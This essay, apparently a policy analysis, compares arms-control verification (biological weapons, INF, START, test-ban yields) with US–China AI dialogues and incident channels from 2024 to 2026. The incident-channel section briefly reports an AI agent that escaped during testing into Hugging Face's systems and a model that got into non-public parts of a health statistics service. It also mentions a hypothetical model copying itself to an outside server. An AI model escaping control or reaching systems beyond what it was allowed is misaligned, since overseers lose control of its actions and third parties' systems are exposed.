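The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same anthrax culture can go into a vaccine or a bomb, so whether the ban applies depends on what the owner intends to do with the culture. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) describes this definition as resilient because it covers inventions that nobody foresaw, but says the treaty's critical weakness is that intent is hard to prove. The Soviet Union signed the convention but cheated by secretly running an enormous weapons program, which a clearer text would not have prevented.

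In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes", and setting threshold quantities below which inspectors would assume that a laboratory was complying. Ward (2004) reports in *The BWC Protocol* that Western delegates feared these thresholds would become "safe harbors" for a continuing Russian program. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it didn't know what the words meant. Ward is a harsh critic of the Russians and infers their motives from their proposals. But a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small legal one within days, so a precise threshold could have protected cheaters whatever Russia intended.

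A treaty can define a ban by purpose and still use numerical thresholds for verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban, and MP-IDSA (2023) notes that it adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities for applying verification measures. A factory that exceeds a threshold is subject to those measures, but a chemical weapon is illegal even below the threshold.

The biological talks collapsed on July 25, 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the model used for chemical weapons didn't fit biology. Few factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and those that do are easy to recognize. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant biological facilities. Mahley argued that inspectors would see only a small sample of these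 and might expose trade secrets and biodefense research, while finding almost nothing in a country that was cheating.

Other governments had the same facts and drew a different conclusion. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger cite an official who said the United States was the only country at the session that didn't support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons for Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" it. The disagreement was partly about how much inspections would find and partly about how much secrecy to risk for a modest gain in confidence.

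Ward's account partly supports the critics of hidden disagreements. To start the talks in 1994, governments agreed on a mandate with incompatible aims. Western countries wanted to strengthen compliance, Russia wanted definitions, and many developing countries wanted easier trade in biotechnology. The governments put off these conflicts and spent more than six years on a text that failed. But the conflicts were visible in the mandate itself, and Mahley said the United States had been raising its objections since 1995, so stating the disagreement openly didn't resolve it.

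The convention is still in force, and its members are again discussing verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, and that a last session was due in December. They resolved most of a dispute about what verification talks might cover by using the purpose-based language of Article I.

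Those delegates also found an accidental ambiguity that nobody stood to gain from misreading. Earlier conferences had asked countries to report "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or once every two years. The other five official language versions all meant every two years, so the delegates fixed the wording during the session, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes.

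### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States had long distinguished spying for national security, which it practices itself, from stealing to help companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), this was the first time a Chinese leader had recognized this distinction. But Xi's description of the pledge to reporters, quoted in Brookings' *To Hack or Not to Hack*, referred to online theft of intellectual property in general and didn't mention intent.

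Suppose Chinese hackers copy turbine drawings from a company that makes engines for both fighters and airliners. The American wording permits the theft if the drawings are for the air force but forbids it if they are for an airliner manufacturer. A state-owned company might use them for both purposes. American investigators could trace the intrusion without learning its purpose.

The pledge began fairly well. The Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* reports that the US director of national intelligence was skeptical within days, but that the first follow-up talks in December were positive. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions in 2016, but said the decline began in mid-2014, before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither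 government trusted the other to judge intent.

Of these cases, the pledge best fits the critics' prediction, because the two sides described its main condition differently from the first day. It also fits an explanation based on China's interests. Stolen designs were still valuable to China in 2018, and by then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less reason to keep a promise made to Obama.

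### Treaties that count things

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty has almost no language about purpose, and inspectors did not have to decide whether a missile was defensive. The two countries exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors checked the lists and watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. For thirteen years, inspectors also monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country.

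The negotiators had settled the political questions earlier, when they chose what to count. They limited only ground-launched missiles and left out those on ships and aircraft, which mattered more to the United States.

A counting rule in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) shows this even better. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the limits that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in December 1987: 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side, carrying 6,000 warheads. A bomber that carried only bombs counted as a single warhead, even if it had room for more than a dozen. Akhromeyev had suggested the rule during an all-night session at Reykjavik, according to a negotiator's memoir from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Americans argued that bombers took hours to reach their targets, which made them unsuited to a surprise attack. The rule expressed that judgment about danger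 as a number, and inspectors could apply it without agreeing with the judgment.

Precise terms therefore prevented disputes over values during inspections, because the negotiators had already dealt with those disputes. This worked only where inspectors could count the weapons. At Reykjavik, the two delegations also spent hours discussing how to verify a limit on cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, but reached no agreement. The two sides eventually left these missiles out of START and covered them in separate political declarations.

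START took effect in 1994 and ran its full fifteen years, but the INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019. From 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile flew less than 500 kilometers and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Inspections had stopped in 2001, so there was no agreed way to settle either claim. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty's clear definition of banned missiles made the accusations specific, but it did not give either country a reason to stay.

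### One magnitude, two yields

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, starting in March 1976. The limit was precise, but the method of measuring a test's yield was uncertain. Politicians chose the number. A Soviet delegate recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left it to the leaders' summit and expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

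American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves, so the local rock mattered, as it had with the magnitude limit proposed in 1960. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the first to reach a distant station. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk, is older and colder and lets more of the energy through. Evernden and Marsh (1987) call the resulting difference "magnitude bias".

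Seismologists have published a formula for each site. The first below is from John Murphy in 1981, and the second is from Frode Ringdal and colleagues in 1992. As in the 1959 formulas, *M* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons.

- Nevada: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.08. The Nevada formula gives log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which is a yield of about 460 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log *Y* = (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about 2.17, which is a yield of about 150 kilotons. Someone who used the Nevada formula would think a legal test was about three times the limit.

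| Magnitude | Yield if the test was in Nevada | Yield if the test was at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| 5.68 | about 150 kilotons | about 44 kilotons |
| 6.08 | about 460 kilotons | about 150 kilotons |

American estimates at first put some Soviet tests at around 300 kilotons, twice the 150-kiloton limit. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting for the difference in rock, which brought the estimates within the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* suggested that the correction was a way to avoid confronting Moscow. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Evernden and Marsh disagreed and blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for geology. Estimates from surface waves, which the hot rock affects much less, supported them, putting the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982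 at nearly the same size, close to 150 kilotons.

According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They also promised to exchange data on the geology of their test sites, but only after ratifying the treaty. The United States refused to ratify until it could verify compliance better, so it didn't receive data that would have helped it do so.

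The two governments got around this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while scientists from the other country took measurements. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they calculated the explosion's yield from the speed of the crushing. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the magnitude that distant stations had recorded.

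The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Relations had improved a great deal by then, which also helped. But the quarrel was mostly about a fact, and the experiment supplied direct evidence that the talks of 1958–59 and the accusations of the 1980s could not provide. Politics had influenced which uncertain estimate people believed and how long the two governments waited to let each other's scientists take measurements.

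### Ambiguity on purpose

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they deliberately leave open so that both sides can sign. At the Washington summit of December 1987, for example, Reagan and Gorbachev still disagreed about testing missile defenses in space. They told their negotiators to draft a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while conducting "research, development, and testing as required, which are permitted by the ABM Treaty".

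The Americans took "testing as required" as permission for realistic tests in space, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Expanded process of dialogue is key legacy of summit*. The Soviets reserved the right to object later and meanwhile relied on Congress, which was still refusing to fund such tests. American officials said openly that the leaders had "agreed to disagree". This was close to the compromise Critch suggests for disputed words.

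The formula let work on START continue, and the two countries signed that treaty in 1991. They never settled what "as required" meant. The question became less urgent because the space weapons were far from ready and then the Soviet Union collapsed. If Congress had paid for a test in 1988, the formula might have caused an angry dispute.

An ambiguity can also be harmless for years before someone exploits it. In 1977, American and Soviet officials discussed a related question under the ABM Treaty, about systems that combined old and new technology. They reached no conclusion, and the United States decided not to press the matter. That avoided a quarrel for eight years but left the Reagan administration more room for its new interpretation of the treaty.

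The United States and China have relied on ambiguity over Taiwan since 1972. In a joint communiqué that year, Washington acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained that there was one China. It said it did not challenge that position, but did not say that it agreed. The wording helped the two governments establish relations and has lasted more than fifty years, though military deterrence and trade have also discouraged either side from forcing the issue.

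These cases count against the strong claim that unresolved differences break agreements. In both, however, the governments knew about the difference and neither had to act on it soon. The cases are weaker evidence about governments that mistakenly believe they have agreed on the same thing.

### What inspectors could measure in AI

Proposals for verifying AI agreements resemble the INF and START treaties more than the ban on biological weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: locating the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. It suggests an ideal agreement might permit development only after international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. But it describes AI safety as too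 poorly understood for that, so it uses limits on computing power as a proxy.

The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days. They would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within a limit of 10²⁶. Real inspections would be harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how to account for computing when machines duplicate operations, how to detect hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips, and how to check a model's output when the same input doesn't always produce exactly the same answer.

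Computing power, like seismic magnitude, implies different things depending on its source. If one country's training methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, it can get as much from 10²⁶ operations as the rival gets from 3 × 10²⁶, so an equal limit would let it train more capable models. Methods also improve, so a limit that kept dangerous models out of reach one year might not do so two years later. Governments could agree to revise the limit regularly, but an efficient developer would have to reveal some of its methods to show how large the correction should be.

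Purpose is much harder to measure. The same chips could train a model to design medicines or toxins, and the operation count would be identical for both. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a military unit exploit them. The fingerprinting and remote attestation methods proposed in 2026 might show what a computer ran, but not why someone ran it or how they planned to use the result. An agreement banning "offensive" AI research would leave inspectors with the same difficulty as the cyber pledge.

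Governments have usually learned a facility's purpose from people who worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989 and told British officials what his institute was for. Ward reports that in the protocol talks of the 1990s, Russia proposed barring investigators from considering evidence from defectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by the state. A government would have to accept these protections for its own scientists before it could ask a rival to do the same.

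## US–China talks on AI, unofficial and official

The United States and China have no AI agreement that inspectors could check. They have a few short official statements and a much longer record of unofficial meetings. The two governments held no official dialogue on AI between a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and another in New York in September 2026. Experts kept meeting, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, which counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

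### What the experts agreed on

The best-known series of talks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants signed a statement with five "red lines" for AI systems. They agreed that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things.

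A communist and a liberal can both sign that list, but somebody would have to decide when an increase in power is undue. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system set electricity prices, likes the results, and lets it allocate water as well. The ministry would consider the system's added power proper because officials approved it, but citizens who had no say might not. Like the stop test, "human approval" doesn't specify which human. The scientists could leave this open because nobody had to apply their statement to a real system.

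Later meetings focused on institutions. In Venice in September 2024, the group asked governments to set up authorities that would register advanced models, report incidents and agree on tripwires, or warning signs that trigger plans prepared in advance. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment, and countries to agree on red lines that others could verify. The participants shared a belief that people must not lose control of AI, which makes them a fairly good example of what Haas called an epistemic community. They didn't claim that their proposals were value-neutral.

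The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it at first. Many participants were foreign-policy and defense specialists, and they discussed weapons, so the subject was plainly political. In 2024 they published interim findings on what AI terms mean in English and Chinese. This work addresses the problem of people agreeing on a term because they understand it differently. A glossary can't settle who should control an AI system, but negotiators who have read one are less likely to think they already agree on the answer.

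In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from eleven countries met in Singapore, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua. Their agenda, the first Singapore Consensus, sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They reasoned that competitors can gain from sharing some safety work, as Boeing and Airbus do. That comparison omits regulators, who can ground either company's aircraft. Like the 2026 edition, the 2025 agenda excluded policy, so the researchers didn't have to discuss who could order an AI model to be withdrawn.

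### Whether governments took notice

Some of these experts have since moved closer to their governments. In February 2025 China presented a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Fu, Yao and the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, who has taken part in the scientists' dialogues, appeared at its launch in Paris. Haas's theory predicts that members of a network will make this kind of move into institutions. But the association is a loose coalition of existing institutes, and its launch doesn't show that any policy changed.

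The Venice statement is a better test of expert influence. It proposed that governments report incidents to each other, and two years later Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for doing so. However, governments have had hotlines since 1963 and could have thought of another without computer scientists. Neither government mentioned tripwires or verifiable red lines when it announced the channel. Those would have been stronger evidence of expert influence, because officials were less likely to think of them on their own.

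Kimmel advises both governments to explain what they need to know and to get closer to the unofficial dialogues, which suggests that officials weren't making much use of them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that American and Chinese researchers are getting fewer opportunities to talk directly. She wants them to be able to meet online or in third countries without risking trouble when they travel later.

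Xiao also writes that expert groups already discuss many of the technical issues, so the main obstacles are "less technical than political". If she is right, another technical consensus would add little until the governments had more confidence in each other.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official dialogue took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold one. Policy officials led both delegations, with Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department heading the American one. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the dialogue's drift into politics to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials, but that mismatch was only partial. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested American restrictions on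 their AI industry. Including more Chinese engineers might have improved the conversation, but it couldn't have removed either complaint.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment in nearly the same words. It is the clearest result of official talks so far. The commitment is a political judgment about who should decide, and neither government had to measure anything to reach it. As with the nuclear locks of the 1960s, the two governments could agree because each would have made the same choice alone.

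The United States had already made this commitment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. China made the same commitment in 2024, only four months after suspending arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Years of unofficial discussion of military AI may have made the idea familiar in Beijing. Beijing also gave up very little by agreeing, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission.

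The statement doesn't cover cases where a leader keeps full control of the decision but launches because an AI system has misread radar data. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Negotiators would then have to define how well a commander must understand a machine's advice for approving it to count as control, which would probably be harder than agreeing on the original statement.

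### From Beijing to New York

Bessent, who went on to lead the American side, described the planned talks on "AI protocols" in political terms from the start. He called them one of the three most important achievements of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He told CNBC that the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading the race.

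Meanwhile, other parts of the American government were punishing Chinese companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries around the time of the visit, and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

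*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) cites a person familiar with the plans who said that China wanted "real engagement and technical discussions" instead of political talks. This claim rests on one anonymous source, but Xiao also writes that Beijing has consistently called for technical engagement and objected to politicized discussion.

The topics that analysts expected China to raise were partly political, however. Chen reports that they included Anthropic's Mythos model, how the United States would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese models with public weights. The last is a question of trade and security policy, and an American negotiator might well have rejected it as outside the scope of a technical meeting. Beijing probably used "technical" in its request to mean something like "practical", as opposed to an exchange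 of grievances, so both governments could have asked for technical talks and still prepared for quite different meetings.

China also gave up some of the advantage it might have gained by defining the subject. Xiao writes that China had no public agenda for the dialogue by early September, and so left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that they left chip export controls out of the discussion, as people who favor a narrow agenda had recommended. But the meeting was still tied to the economic rivalry. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*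 (2026). The same round of consultations dealt with tariffs. So a treasury secretary and trade officials reached the most detailed plan so far in a setting that people who favor a narrow agenda would have advised against.

### One channel with two names

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on September 25 that Xi's summit in Washington that week had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, in separate statements.

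According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On the same day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described a dialogue on artificial intelligence and didn't mention the new term. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

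| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Work areas named in public | Testing before release, human authority over major decisions, prompt alerts | None |
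| After the Shenzhen summit | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would far outperform people at almost everything. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the different names may have no practical effect. They could matter if someone wanted an excuse to dismiss a report. If an AI system at a Chinese hospital gave thousands of patients wrong diagnoses, Beijing might report it as an AI incident, and an American official could reply that it had nothing to do with superintelligence. The two governments seem very unlikely to fall out over that.

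The lack of a definition of an incident is a more serious problem. Washington first proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, Stan reports, while Bessent later spoke of any "serious incident". This leaves room for disagreement about real cases. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into parts of an Australian health statistics service that weren't open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Whether a government expected an alert would depend on why it had joined the arrangement, as with the hypothetical model that copied itself to an outside server.

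Xiao describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent. Xiao uses the case to argue for cooperation. It also suggests that, because anyone can download such a model, companies may cooperate across borders before any government has decided whether to send an alert.

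According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for alerts. Officials could have begun developing these criteria in the autumn without discussing political values, by each marking which of ten past incidents they would have reported. They would have learned from their disagreements where their purposes differed.

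### Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". His framing was more technical than anything he had said in May, although it came with talk of competing for supremacy. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

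On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article quotes neither man on military AI.

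Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

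These versions would permit different things. If an unmanned boat rammed a smaller one that came too close, without a human making the decision, it would violate a rule that humans must be involved in any military decision. It probably wouldn't violate a rule that covers only major operations, unless the collision started a war. China's published wording doesn't make clear which version Xi accepted, or whether he thought he had accepted a military rule. The nuclear statement of 2024 doesn't have this problem, because both governments published the same commitment.

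Bessent may have been speaking loosely on television, and the two governments may have a more careful text that they haven't released. Even so, American officials could later cite a promise that Chinese officials don't remember making. Critics of the technical framing would recognize this kind of misunderstanding, but here the cause is that the leaders announced an agreement on an openly political subject without a common text, not that anyone claimed to be neutral.

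Trump rejected broader rules on the same trip. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him, from White House pool reports, as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation. One version is presumably a mishearing. Opposing globalist regulation would leave room for American laws and for deals with China, whereas opposing robust regulation would rule out strict rules from anyone. The "globalist" version fits what Kratsios wrote after the September summit, when he supported dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance".

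It is unclear whether the round due in November took place as a separate meeting. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had announced no date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the November round. But neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of specialists or an exchange of test methods. The presidents talked for an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so their conversation would be a poor substitute for a specialist session.

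### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel's September poll covered seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six participants in unofficial dialogues. They rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

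The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed over whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Participants in the unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

Kimmel explained the highest combined scores partly by saying that governments can discuss those topics technically, but this fits only one of the officials' two favorites. Software repair is technical, and both countries use much of the same open-source code. Nuclear risk is as political as any subject between them, but Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on it. Former negotiators may have wanted topics with a precedent or an obvious shared interest, whether or not engineers could handle them.

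Xiao thinks that protecting children and helping workers who lose jobs to AI may be the least politically sensitive subjects for the US and Chinese governments, even though both subjects depend heavily on values, such as how much freedom a teenager should have online. Her examples of cooperation against misuse include coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, which also involve values because the two governments would have to decide what is false.

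The poll relies on Kimmel's own contacts, and it is also too small to support fine distinctions. If the seven former officials' scores for a topic added up to 20, the average would be 2.86, just below the midpoint of 3. If one of them had scored it two points higher, the average would be 3.14, just above the midpoint.

The gap between the groups is probably more reliable than the ranking of topics, because it appeared on nearly every question. It has at least two possible explanations. The former officials had watched many dialogues with China fail, so they may have judged the chances of success better. Or they may have been judging AI talks by older disputes, while the other group had seen Chinese experts take the risks seriously.

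### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

China's suspension of talks with the US in August 2022 suggests that calling a subject technical does not protect it when relations break down. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that month, China stopped several exchanges at once, including climate talks, cooperation against drug trafficking, and regular meetings where naval and air officers discussed how to avoid collisions. Collision avoidance is about as close as military talks get to an engineering problem like bridge safety, and both sides benefit from it.

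Shared interest didn't initially protect these talks either. China apparently suspended them to show displeasure, choosing them because Washington wanted them. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. Military talks and cooperation on drugs resumed only after the two met again in California a year later. Kimmel adds two earlier crises that led to major cutbacks in contact: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

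Personal ties didn't prevent the suspension, but they may have made the recovery faster. The American and Chinese climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for years and spoke informally while the suspension lasted. In November 2023 they issued a joint statement on cutting emissions.

A hotline is supposed to work when other talks have stopped. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on a line the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese military didn't connect the call. China's defense ministry later said the United States hadn't created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

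The telephone worked, but the two governments disagreed about what a crisis call was for. Washington treated the line as safety equipment, to be used most when relations were worst. Beijing treated answering as a political gesture, which it would withhold from a government that had just offended it. The agreement on the equipment did not resolve this difference and may have hidden it.

The AI incident channel could fail in the same way. If an American company's agent disrupted a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would urgently need to know whether it was an accident. They might still refuse a call from Washington because answering would look like accepting the explanation. Xiao suggests starting with designated contacts in the relevant agencies, since the people who manage national crises lack much of the expertise. A specialist might be able to take a call that a minister couldn't, although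 Beijing stopped the 2022 collision-avoidance meetings, which were also between specialists.

A promise to answer calls would therefore help more than better equipment. The two governments could agree that acknowledging an alert doesn't mean accepting blame, and test the line every month so that answering it wouldn't signal anything. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither commitment has yet been tested in a crisis over Taiwan.

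### What the technical framing contributed

The framing did some of what its advocates expected. American officials kept chips out of the September proposal, and Bessent's November agenda included an exchange of testing practices that each government could use without adopting the other's laws. He also insisted that human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That let him defend one agreement with China the week his government was tightening chip controls. Kratsios offered conservatives a similar defense by separating dialogue from global governance.

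These signs of political cover appeared only after the two presidents had agreed to talk, at a time when Bessent was speaking of spreading American values. In early September, two weeks before he proposed the alert system, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The September agreement happened anyway, so talk of an AI race doesn't make cooperation impossible.

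Summit politics explains the timing better. The agreement to hold talks in Geneva, the nuclear statement, the new dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding all came out of meetings between presidents. In Geneva, officials met without their leaders and produced no joint result. Leaders like to save announcements for summits, so some of these agreements may have been ready earlier. But the presidents planned four meetings in 2026 and needed something to announce at each. Kimmel observes that governments sometimes want an item for a contentious summit document, or want to look like a responsible power, without intending to do much about the issue.

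Beijing also had wider reasons to keep the meetings friendly. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that China wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A modest AI dialogue could serve that purpose whatever the two sides called it. The dialogue didn't prevent the chip restrictions of November 16, but China kept both it and the summit.

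The Mythos announcement gave both governments a reason to talk about AI, and the crowded calendar of summits explains the dates of the talks. Chen reports that the model's hacking potential was leading Chinese authorities to consider limiting foreign access to China's strongest models. Authorities considering such limits don't need an American engineer to persuade them that the risk exists. The technical framing seems to have affected mainly the agenda, which is still the least developed part of the arrangement.

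The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, a collapse of the truce would show whether officials valued the dialogue for its own sake. If specialists kept exchanging test results while tariffs rose, that would be much stronger evidence that the technical framing helps rivals cooperate than anything from 2026.

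## Rival factions within a country

The United States and China could each use its own name for their AI dialogue, but political factions within a country share one government, so whichever holds power chooses a public institute's name and remit. In 2025, officials removed "safety" from the names of the British and American AI safety institutes and of the international network that linked them.

### What the institutes dropped

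Britain moved first, on February 14, 2025, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said that its work "won't change".

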